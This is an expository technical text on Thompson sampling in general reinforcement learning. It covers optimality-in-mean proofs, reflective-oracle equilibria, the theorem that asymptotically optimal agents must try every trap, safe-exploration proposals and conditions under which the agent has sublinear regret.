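BayesExp and Inq explore to gain information. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, has no separate exploration rule and relies on its random draws of environments. Leike and colleagues proved that a version of this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, including stochastic ones.

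### The algorithm

The designer chooses tolerances ε_t that decrease to 0, such as 1/√t. The agent then repeats two steps forever:

1. Draw an environment ρ at random, using the current weights w(ρ | h_t) as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, which is one effective horizon.

The Bayes-optimal agent stayed with the safe arm forever when it gave a weight of 0.05 to the environment ν_good, where the second arm always gives 1, and 0.95 to ν_bad, where it always gives 0. A Thompson sampler with the same weights draws ν_good once in 20 draws on average, and then it pulls the second arm. If the true environment is ν_good and each draw lasts 44 steps (the horizon for γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01), on average the sampler wastes about 840 steps on the safe arm before it finds the better one. If the true environment is ν_bad, it also draws ν_good eventually, sees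 a reward of 0 and never draws ν_good again, but it may keep pulling the useless arm until its next draw, at the end of the 44 steps.

Committing for a horizon helps because some experiments give a result only at the end. Recall the 22-step path that gives no reward along the way and may lead to a reward of 1 per step. Suppose half of the agent's weight is on environments in which the path currently leads to the reward. An agent that commits for a horizon has an even chance, at each draw, of walking the whole path. An agent that drew a new environment at every step, and turned back whenever the path was closed in that environment, would have to draw an open path 22 times in a row. Its chance of doing so from any given start is about one in 4 million, and it would learn nothing from the first 21 steps.

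The agent does not need to commit to a policy for longer than a horizon, since the later steps carry at most a fraction ε_t of the weight. The tolerance ε_t has to shrink because a fixed tolerance would permanently leave that fraction of the weight out of account.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with a new sample from the posterior at every step. They showed that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes and under assumptions about the posterior that Leike and colleagues call "arguably quite strong". The 2016 theorem requires neither a finite class nor those assumptions. It also puts no condition on how fast the horizon grows, whereas Inq requires a bounded horizon and BayesExp requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

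### Why random draws are enough

Leike gives an informal explanation that sorts the environments in the class by what happens when the agent draws them.

Drawing an environment whose optimal policy also does well in the true environment μ does no harm. If the agent draws one that predicts more reward than μ can deliver, it receives less than predicted, which lowers that environment's weight. The remaining environments predict too little reward, and acting on one of them may teach the agent nothing, just as pulling the safe arm gives no information about the other arm. But the true environment keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or something equally good, and then receives more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted.

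This argument is close to a proof for deterministic environments. In the stochastic case, a good environment can produce a run of bad rewards, and it is hard to say how much a lower-than-expected reward should shift the weights. Leike and colleagues therefore use a different argument that doesn't follow individual draws.

### The proof, step by step

**The weights converge.** Under the agent's current beliefs, the expected weight of any environment after the next step equals its weight now. In the example of the two bandits with swapped payout rates, one pull moves the weight of the first bandit from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. The agent assigns these outcomes equal probability, so the expected weight is still 1/2. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

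So far, this convergence is established only under the agent's mixture ξ. But any event with probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 in the true environment μ, so the weights converge there too. The weight of μ does not converge to 0 because its inverse has a finite limit, as in the proof for Inq.

Eventually, a finite set of environments holds, say, 99% of the weight, each of their weights stays above some positive number, and the weights barely change. These environments, the survivors, include the true environment, and which others survive depends on the history.

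**The surviving environments eventually give nearly the same forecasts of what the agent will see.** The total variation distance between two environments' forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If ν were the true environment, the distance between ν's forecasts and the mixture's would tend to 0 under the policy the agent follows, by the convergence result for Bayesian learners in the first section. The average of this distance over the agent's beliefs about which environment is true therefore also tends to 0. Taking the expectation under the true environment μ instead multiplies the average by at most the constant 1/w(μ), so it still tends to 0. An environment whose weight stays above 0.1 can't differ from the mixture by more than ten times the average.

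So far this holds for any policy, including the Bayes-optimal one, which may still be stuck with a safe arm.

**The survivors agree about each other's best policies.** The proof of this uses the random draws. Suppose every survivor keeps a weight of at least 0.1. Then at each draw, the agent has a probability of at least 0.1 of following any given survivor's optimal policy for a whole horizon. From a step between two draws, the horizon extends past the next draw, so the proof uses the probability, at least 0.01, that the agent draws the same environment twice in a row.

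The agent's actual behaviour is thus a mixture that gives each of these policies a weight of at least 1%. For any two surviving environments, the difference between their predictions under the actual behaviour is therefore at least 1% of the difference under any one of these policies. Since the difference under the actual behaviour tends to 0, the difference under each policy does too. For example, once the survivors' predictions under the actual behaviour are within 0.0001 of each other, their predictions under every survivor's optimal policy are within 0.01.

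**Any surviving environment yields a near-optimal policy.** Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if two environments give nearly the same probabilities for what happens under a policy over the next horizon, the policy has nearly the same value in both. Suppose the agent has drawn a surviving environment ρ, a policy's values in ρ and μ differ by at most 0.02, including the small weight beyond the horizon, and the best policy for μ is worth 0.80 in μ.

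- The best policy for μ is then worth at least 0.78 in ρ.
- The best policy for ρ is at least as good in ρ, so it is also worth at least 0.78 there.
- Back in μ, the best policy for ρ is therefore worth at least 0.76.

The agent loses at most 0.04 by acting on ρ, even if ρ is false. More generally, for any β and δ above 0, the gap at every sufficiently late time step is below 6β with probability at least 1 − 6δ. The gap therefore tends to 0 in probability, which is equivalent to optimality in mean.

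The agent's beliefs concentrate on environments that look the same as the true environment μ under the policies it might follow, but it does not have to identify μ. Suppose a third arm gives a reward of either 0.1 or 0.3 while the safe arm gives 1/2. The third arm is never optimal, so a Thompson sampler never pulls it and never learns which reward it gives. BayesExp would pull it to find out. Leike and colleagues therefore describe Thompson sampling as the more reward-oriented way to explore.

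### Finishing a test that has become a mistake

The proof does not cover the 1% of weight outside the set of survivors. The agent occasionally draws one of those environments and must then act as if it were the true one for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues use an example they developed with Stuart Armstrong to show that this rules out strong optimality.

There are two actions, α and β, and discounting is geometric. In environment ν_∞, playing β at the starting point gives a reward of 1/2. Playing α gives 0 and takes the agent to a halfway point. From there, β gives 0 and returns the agent to the start, while a second α gives 0 and forces it to take at least one more unrewarded step before it can return. Environment ν_k is identical to ν_∞ up to step k, but after that, two α's in a row make a reward of 1 available.

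Suppose the true environment is ν_∞. Any ν_k that the agent hasn't yet tested has predicted everything correctly, so its weight is at least as large as at the start. The agent therefore eventually draws such an environment and plays α twice to test it. The failed test refutes every ν_k whose path should have been open by then, but infinitely many others remain, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many tests.

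Consider the moment when it stands at the halfway point. The best it can do is turn back, which gives 0 now and 1/2 at every later step, for a value of γ/2. But every environment that recommends the first α also recommends the second, and the agent has committed itself for a horizon. Its value is at most γ²/2. The gap is at least

(γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.45 − 0.405 = 0.045 for γ = 0.9. It returns to this size infinitely often, so it doesn't tend to 0. The loss can be much larger if the agent repeats the test until its next draw is due, because then it earns almost nothing for the rest of the horizon, and the gap is close to 0.45.

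These tests become extremely rare. If ν_∞ has a prior weight of 1/2, each ν_k has a weight of 1/(2k(k+1)), and a test fails at step 1,000, then the chance that a later draw leads to another test rises towards 1 in 1,002 but never exceeds it. With ε_t = 1/√t, the next test typically comes tens of thousands of steps later, and the one after that takes millions. A test is very unlikely at any given late step, which is all that optimality in mean requires.

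Leike and colleagues expected that, under strong assumptions about the discount function, drawing a new environment at every step would give strong optimality, since the agent could then turn back halfway. Leike adds that this would be very inefficient in practice. Inq, which redraws its decision to explore at every step, has the same inefficiency.

### Is it weakly optimal?

Leike and colleagues explicitly leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, and so does Leike's thesis. Cohen and colleagues write that Thompson sampling had been shown to be "weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments", but the proof they cite establishes optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality.

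For the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), the earlier argument against deterministic agents also works against Thompson sampling. Let the class consist of that argument's environment μ and its twins, in which a long enough run of downs unlocks a higher reward. In μ, the agent keeps drawing twins that it hasn't refuted, and it commits to each for a horizon. At step t the horizon is longer than t, so the agent completes infinitely many runs of downs from some step t to step 2t. By the earlier calculation, its average gap does not tend to 0.

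This does not settle the question for geometric discounting, or for any other discount function whose horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. No one seems to have published a proof either way, so it is safer to claim only that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean.

### What the exploration costs

A family of bandits shows how much reward a Thompson sampler may give up for its guarantee. Each bandit has n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives slightly less than 1, one of the other n arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. The bandits differ only in which arm gives exactly 1, and all are equally likely at the start.

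With n = 100, a reward of 0.99 on arm 1, and γ = 0.9, trying one of the other arms succeeds with probability 0.01. No later reward can exceed 1, so a plan that begins that way is worth at most 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.901. The Bayes-optimal agent prefers the certain 0.99 from arm 1. It learns nothing from that arm, so it stays there forever and loses 0.01 per step.

A Thompson sampler never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not optimal in any bandit in the family. It draws a bandit, pulls that bandit's best arm, usually gets 0, and draws another. Leike and colleagues estimate its regret over n steps at about n/2, which is 50 here, compared with 1 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Their estimate assumes that the agent pulls each wrong arm only once. If it instead follows each wrong draw for a horizon of 44 steps, it tries only two or three arms in the first 100 steps and loses about 98 of the 100 units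 of reward it could have had.

| | Loss in the first 100 steps | Loss before it finds the perfect arm | Loss per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | 1 | never finds it | 0.01 |
| Thompson sampling, one pull per draw | about 50 | about 50 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, 44 pulls per draw | about 98 | about 2,200 | 0 |

The Thompson sampler eventually comes out ahead, after about 5,000 steps with one pull per draw and about 220,000 steps with 44 pulls per draw. But for an agent with γ = 0.9, even the faster version has a value of only about 0.1 at the first step, because nearly all of the discount weight falls on the period of failed pulls.

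The prior can also make a Thompson sampler behave much like AIXI. In AIXI's class the mixture ξ is itself one of the environments, so the designer may give it a weight of 0.99, which doesn't change with experience. The optimal policy for ξ is the Bayes-optimal one, so the sampler behaves like AIXI in 99% of its draws and scores almost as high on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. It is still optimal in mean, which AIXI is not. The other 1% of draws provide the exploration that AIXI lacks, so the sampler has better information when it chooses actions as AIXI would.

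### Uncountable classes and the missing rate

The proof divides by the prior weight of the true environment and takes a minimum over the weights of the surviving environments. Both steps fail if the class is uncountable. For example, if a bandit's payout probability can be any number between 0 and 1, a uniform prior gives each exact value weight 0, including the true one. Thompson sampling still works well for such bandits, and others have proved good regret bounds for it by other methods. Leike and colleagues list uncountable classes as future work. The class of all computable environments avoids the difficulty because only countably many payout probabilities are computable.

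The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, because the proof does not bound how long the weights take to settle and the forecasts to merge. The safe-arm example suggests why we can't expect a single bound for the whole class. If the true environment had a weight of one in a million instead of 0.05, the agent would need a million draws on average, or 44 million steps, to find the better arm. An infinite countable class always contains environments with weights smaller than any given positive number. In environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, the theorem does imply sublinear regret under mild conditions on the discount function, but again without a rate.

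### Agents that model one another

Everything above assumes that the true environment belongs to the class, which is hard to satisfy when the environment contains another learner. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Each player is part of the other's environment. If both are Thompson samplers over all computable environments, neither is computable, because no computable policy is optimal in mean in that class. Each player's environment is therefore generally outside its class. A larger class doesn't obviously help, since a Thompson sampler over the larger class may also fall outside it.

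Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 for Bayesian players in infinitely repeated games. They showed that if each player gives positive prior probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. This condition is the original form of the "grain of truth" assumption behind AIQI. The difficulty is finding a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

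Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall a small class of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed step, which may be infinite, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player's best response to any belief about which of these strategies it faces is also in the class. But the class covers only one known game and very few strategies. For richer classes, the literature after 1993 was mostly impossibility results.

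#### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues offered a way around this problem by introducing the reflective oracles mentioned in connection with AIQI. A program with access to random numbers can query such an oracle about whether some program, possibly one that uses the same oracle, outputs a given symbol with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

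This freedom prevents a program from making the oracle wrong by doing the opposite of what it predicts. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability of α would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, where a random answer is allowed.

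The oracle also handles programs that sometimes never halt, by assigning the missing probability to possible outputs. Every program then defines a proper environment, and listing them all gives a countable class that contains all computable environments, as well as environments that contain agents using the oracle.

Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein applied the Thompson-sampling theorem to this class in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues present the argument as follows. Given a suitable prior, a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling over the class. A game whose other players are Thompson samplers is therefore an environment in the class. The theorem applies to each player separately, so each player's gap tends to 0 in probability. The gap is how far a player's value falls short of the best it could get against these opponents in this game. For every ε, the probability that a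 player's strategy is within ε of a best response therefore tends to 1. When every player's strategy is within ε of a best response, the players are playing an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.52 at every step, and a win gives a reward of 1. A best response wins 52% of the time and a fair coin toss wins 50% of the time, so the coin toss is within 0.02 of a best response.

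The players can start without knowing the rules of the game, how many opponents they have, or whether they have any. The game doesn't have to be repeated. Optimality in mean is enough for the argument. A Bayes-optimal agent could not replace the Thompson sampler, because it might stop exploring while it is still far from a best response.

#### Bayesian players and the impossibility results

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 work was the first to solve the grain of truth problem, but it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version, which concerns Bayes-optimal players. They provide one for repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. In matching pennies, Bayes-optimal players who care almost only about the current round eventually come close to tossing fair coins, although Bayes-optimality does not require an agent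 to randomise.

This seems to conflict with a theorem of John Nachbar, which says that no class of strategies can meet four natural-looking conditions at once, but the oracle's class violates one of them. That condition is, roughly, that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that only takes actions the randomised strategy takes with substantial probability. The oracle's class contains a randomised strategy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle forecasts for the t-th program on the list. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on that list, and at the step matching its position it takes an action that the randomised strategy never takes there.

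Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the strategies are too. The assumption that all players use the same oracle is more troubling. Two oracles may settle the undetermined cases differently, so a player using one might have no grain of truth about a player using the other. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

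Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can both cooperate, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a grain-of-truth assumption, these agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs about itself and the others. The theorem for Thompson samplers instead compares each player's strategy with the best response in the actual game.

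## Traps and the danger of trying everything

As the first section explained, an agent that has ruined its prospects can still count as asymptotically optimal. If the class of environments is large enough, an agent must also keep taking risks to be asymptotically optimal.

### One irreversible choice

Suppose an agent must go left or right at step 1. In environment A, going left gives a reward of 1 forever and going right gives 0 forever. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in when it chooses, and nothing it does later can change its rewards. Leike credits this example to Hutter.

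A policy that goes left with probability p loses (1−p)m units of expected reward over m steps in A, and pm units in B. The two losses add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more.

| Probability of going left | Loss over 1,000 steps in A | Loss over 1,000 steps in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |

Every policy therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments, but it is strongly asymptotically optimal in both because the gap is 0 from step 2 onward.

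Knowing more about the problem doesn't help unless it indicates which action is good. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that if both environments are equally likely, no algorithm can have expected regret below m/2, even if it knows everything else about them.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* describes a similar problem for an algorithm that chooses between the advice of two experts. One expert always prays and the other always curses, and a single curse sends the algorithm to hell for good. A possible remedy is to judge both experts from the situation the algorithm has reached. After one curse, the praying expert is in hell too, so the algorithm no longer does worse than its best expert. Asymptotic optimality also judges the agent from the situation it has reached, so it doesn't count the loss from falling into a trap, even though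 the agent still suffers it.

### The "curiosity" theorem

Besides ignoring past disasters, the definition of asymptotic optimality gives the agent a reason to seek them out. Leike and colleagues warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*.

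The theorem concerns events, which are sets of possible infinite histories. "The agent gets destroyed" is one example. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring forever,
- a computable plan, which fixes an action after every history,
- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε above 0,

such that following the plan for k steps from any of these situations would make the event happen with probability greater than ε. "Recognisable" means that a program can tell from the history whether the agent is in such a situation.

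For example, suppose a robot keeps returning to a bridge without railings, where two steps to the left would send it over the edge with probability 0.5. Its destruction is then accessible infinitely often, with k = 2 and any ε below 0.5. Cohen and colleagues say that an event "becomes inaccessible" if it is not accessible infinitely often.

They also assume that, with probability 1, the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some bound less than 1 (the No Heaven Assumption). The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth never has a value above 0.941. The assumption also holds if the agent always gets a reward of 0.99.

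Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent is therefore either destroyed or what the paper calls "incapacitated".

### Why the agent must try everything

The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs forever, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will follow each computable plan from that situation infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps.

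Suppose first that the plan is a single step, and that the robot returns to the bridge forever but steps left there only seven times. Let ν be an environment that is identical to the true environment μ until the robot steps left on the bridge for the eighth time, and from then on gives a reward of 1 at every step. A program for ν needs only the program for μ, a test for being on the bridge, and a counter. So ν is computable, and the robot must be strongly optimal in it.

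In ν, the optimal value is 1 whenever the robot is on the bridge, because it could step left. But the robot never takes that eighth step, so it has the same experiences as in μ. If it acts at random, its value in ν also includes some chance that it will step left later, but that chance tends to 0 along any history in which it never does. Its value in ν therefore approaches its value in μ, which the No Heaven Assumption keeps below 1 by some margin. Infinitely often, the robot's value in ν falls short of the optimal value by more than a fixed part of that margin, so the robot is not strongly optimal in ν. To be strongly optimal, it has to keep stepping left.

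The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. An earlier section described a policy that plays down with probability 1/∛t in an environment where up gives 1/2 and down gives 0. It makes infinitely many runs of three downs but only finitely many runs of four. Suppose that after the last run of four, another run of four would unlock a reward of 1 forever, starting with the fourth down. Each time the agent has just played down three times, one more down would be worth 1, but the agent almost certainly gets only about 1/2. Strong optimality in all computable environments therefore requires infinitely many runs of four. The same argument applies to runs of five, and so on.

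This reasoning also applies to plans that look worthless at the start. With γ = 0.9, a plan that earns nothing for 99 steps and 1 on every later step has a value of only 0.00003 at its first step. A strongly optimal agent still has to carry out such plans infinitely often.

### How the risk accumulates

Suppose destruction is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent follows the dangerous plan for k steps infinitely often, and infinitely many of these attempts don't overlap. The agent survives each of those with probability at most 1−ε, so it survives n of them with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

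An agent that takes a 1% fatal risk 100 times has a 37% chance of survival, and after 500 times the chance is 0.66%. If the risk is one in a million, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 700,000 attempts and to 1% after about 4.6 million. Making each attempt safer by a fixed factor only delays the agent's death if it keeps taking the risk.

However, the theorem does not specify when this outcome will occur. An agent can avoid a dangerous plan for longer than any physical machine could run and still be asymptotically optimal. For example, the agent with random bursts of exploration could take an extremely long time to try one particular sequence of 22 actions. The theorem therefore does not show that such an agent is dangerous within a realistic period, but the optimality guarantee does not cover that period either.

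Cohen and colleagues also tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid where each tile contained a permanent trap with probability 0.2. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step, while a working dispenser gave 1. The agents explored until they fell into the traps. The experiment illustrates the danger of trying everything but doesn't test the lemma, which concerns agents that return to the same risk over an infinite lifetime.

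### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent can neglect opportunities that come up rarely enough, so the corresponding theorem requires the situation to recur "regularly", meaning that it takes up a lasting share of the agent's time. Arising at every tenth step counts as regular, but arising only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not. Under this theorem, with probability 1, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

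The published proof seems to have a gap for long plans. It shows that the agent can't spend a lasting share of its time one step short of an untried reward, then concludes that the agent is in that position only finitely often. But a weakly optimal agent could be in that position infinitely often, though increasingly rarely.

The gap matters in the environment where up gives 1/2 and down gives 0. Let γ be 0.9, and consider an agent that usually plays up, explores in random bursts of growing length, and always plays up after 50 downs in a row. If it observes something inconsistent with this environment, it switches permanently to a known weakly optimal policy.

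The agent never plays down 100 times in a row. Even if such a run unlocked a reward of 1 forever, starting it would be worth far less than playing up. The agent would therefore lose by staying with up only when it was already well into a run, which is rare. If an improvement would be worth starting on for a lasting share of the time, the agent's bursts will eventually uncover it. The agent is therefore weakly optimal in every computable environment, even though it never tries 100 consecutive downs, a sequence it could start at any moment.

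The proof works for plans short enough to be worth starting, up to seven steps in this example. It also works for plans of any fixed length if the agent's horizon grows without limit, because those steps then carry a vanishing share of the remaining weight. Under the same conditions, the argument extends to optimality in mean, since an expected gap that tends to 0 also has an average that tends to 0.

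Cohen and colleagues state that three proposed agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption.

### What "incapacitated" covers

The theorem allows the agent to survive if it no longer has any way to get destroyed, and how bad this is depends on what "incapacitated" includes. Cohen and colleagues concede that the term doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They argue that for a person or an autopilot, losing every means of self-destruction would involve a huge loss of other abilities. They note that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

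They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because any simple definition invites objections. If it meant that all future rewards are 0, for instance, an agent might count as destroyed even though a copy of it was still running on another machine. They suggest that the event could be the set of all histories after which a particular person would judge that the agent had been destroyed. The theorem applies to this event as to any other.

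Still, an event can become inaccessible in the formal sense without any loss of ability. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre gets safer with practice, so that the first attempt destroys the agent with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on. The agent's chance of surviving infinitely many attempts is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the agent survives, the risk eventually stays below any fixed ε. Assuming there are no other dangers, its destruction has then become inaccessible, but the agent is more skilled than before. The authors' pessimistic interpretation therefore needs a further premise, that some dangers never shrink towards zero however experienced the agent becomes. This is plausible for an agent in the physical world, but the theorem does not prove it.

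### Narrowing the class

The lemma requires environments in which repeating a plan enough times unlocks a permanent reward of 1. It applies however unlikely the agent considers them. A Bayes-optimal agent could give such an environment a weight of 2^(−1,000) and ignore it, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. Even if it reliably gets 0.99 per step, it must keep risking all its future reward for a possible gain of 0.01 per step.

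The designer could leave such environments out of the class. If falling off the bridge ends all reward in every environment in the class, an agent can be optimal without ever trying it. The designer then has to know which plans are dangerous and which promises are false, but a universal agent was supposed to do without that knowledge. If the designer wrongly excludes the true environment, the guarantee no longer applies.

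Making the class smaller without such knowledge does not always remove the need to gamble. Two environments are the fewest that leave the agent anything to learn, and an agent whose class contains only A and B still cannot avoid gambling.

A finite class limits the number of experiments an agent needs. In a class of 1,000 environments, the optimistic agent for deterministic environments makes at most 999 wrong predictions. But if each of those mistakes came from a test with a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving all 999 would be about 0.004%.

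### Assuming that every state can be reached again

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, so that no mistake is permanent. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* defends such restrictions by arguing that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in problems like the choice between A and B.

Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem in one sense justifies the assumption of ergodicity, because it shows how bleak a learner's prospects are without it. But they think the theorem also undermines the practical relevance of results that depend on the assumption. They contrast assuming ergodicity with the common assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real environment because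 it doesn't account for the possibility of catastrophe.

The criticism is strongest for agents that explore in the physical world. A chess program can start a new game after every defeat, and a simulated car can crash any number of times. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to training agents only in such controlled settings, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment.

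*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a variation on Russian roulette to explain a second meaning of "ergodic". In this sense, a reward process is non-ergodic if the average over many separate runs can differ from the average over time in a single run. Suppose a fast route gives a robot a reward of 1 per completed trip but has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, while a slow route safely gives 0.5. If many new robots make one trip each, the fast route earns an average of 0.99. A single robot that always takes the fast route completes an average of only 99 trips before it is destroyed, and the slow route earns more than that in 199 trips. An evaluation that restarts the robot after every trip would not show this difference.

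### When it is reasonable to stop exploring

The theorem helps explain why Cohen and colleagues think AIXI may be right to stop exploring. They conclude that safe-exploration researchers need to decide what they are trying to achieve, because familiar goals such as asymptotic optimality are unsuitable in dangerous environments.

They suggest human childhood as a model. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. This works only if someone else already knows the dangers, so in the same paper they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

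Work on the problem since 2025 has mostly changed the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier approaches by whether they assume that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. They place asymptotic optimality in the first group, because an agent in hell counts as successful under it. They consider it unsuitable for high-stakes uses, because a robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

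*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) starts from the same two-way choice, in which an agent can do no better than guess, but also assumes that the agent can always safely abstain. In the example with A and B, abstaining could be a third action with a guaranteed reward of 0.5. An agent that abstained forever would never end up with nothing, but it would not learn which action is good and would still have a regret of m/2.

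In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) restate the result that asymptotically optimal agents must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent. They add that no agent can guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. Their agent defers to mentors for exploration and otherwise maximises expected reward under a prior that allows for a very large loss, −L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

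This reverses the effect of the untried reward in the lemma. Suppose L = 99 and an unfamiliar plan has a value of 1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0, so an agent that can safely get 0.5 declines it. If the worst possible reward were 0 instead, the plan's expected value would be 0.99 and the agent would accept it.

Caution hurts performance when the world is safer than the agent assumes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments with a "trap bandit", in which the world is either safe or risky. The cautious agent prepares for the worst case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, it had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

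## When asymptotic optimality implies low regret

Regret counts everything an agent loses from the first step on, so no agent can keep it low in every environment that contains traps. If mistakes are not permanent, early losses should matter less and less for an agent whose gap to the optimal value tends to 0. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that optimality in mean implies sublinear regret if the environment is "recoverable" and the discount function meets three conditions.

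### Recoverability

Write π* for the policy with the highest discounted value in the environment μ. Then μ is recoverable if

sup over π of | E_μ^π*[V_μ^∗(h_t)] − E_μ^π[V_μ^∗(h_t)] | → 0.

The definition compares two agents in separate copies of μ. One follows the optimal policy π* throughout, while the other follows an arbitrary policy until step t and π* from then on. The difference between their expected values at step t must tend to 0 as t grows, even for the worst choice of the second agent's initial policy.

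A bandit meets this condition trivially, because past pulls don't affect the arms' future rewards. The environment with a single choice between left and right fails it, because the difference stays at 1 forever. Recoverability requires only that an agent can recover once it acts optimally, so it is weaker than ergodicity, under which an agent gets back to every state whatever it does.

### From small gaps to low regret

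The theorem assumes that the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and that the horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t for every ε. If μ is recoverable and a policy π is optimal in mean in μ, then the regret R_m(π, μ) is o(m).

The proof first compares the agent with the policy that earns the highest total reward over the first m steps. Suppose that at some late step t, the optimal value from the agent's history is 0.80 on average and the agent's own value is 0.79. Because μ is recoverable, the optimal value from the other policy's history can't be much higher than 0.80. Say it is at most 0.81. That policy's own value can't exceed this, so it is at most 0.02 higher than the agent's. The definition of recoverability has to cover all policies at once because the best policy may be different for each m.

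The second part turns discounted values into plain sums. Let d_k be the rival's expected reward at step k minus the agent's, so the regret is d_1 + … + d_m. The first part shows that from some step t₀ on, the discounted averages

D_t = (γ_t d_t + γ_{t+1} d_{t+1} + …)/Γ_t

all stay below a small ε. One can add up these averages with weights chosen so that each d_k from step t₀ to step m counts exactly once. With γ = 0.9, the weight is 10 for the first average and 1 for each later one. For example, the difference at step t₀+1 has a coefficient of 0.09 in the first average and 0.1 in the second, and 10 × 0.09 + 0.1 = 1.

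The averages that start shortly before step m also include rewards after m, which don't belong in the regret. Correcting for them costs about one horizon. The result is

R_m ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1+ε)/(1−ε),

where the first term assumes that the agent loses everything up to step t₀. If t₀ = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the three terms after a million steps are 10,000, about 9,900 and 45, or 2% of the steps. After 100 million steps the bound is about 1%. A smaller ε may need a much larger t₀, but t₀ doesn't depend on m, so its share eventually vanishes.

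### Thompson sampling and the informed agent

Because Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class, it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, given a suitable discount function. The Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. The earlier safe-arm example is recoverable, but if the second arm gives a reward of 1, the agent that never tries it has a regret of m/2.

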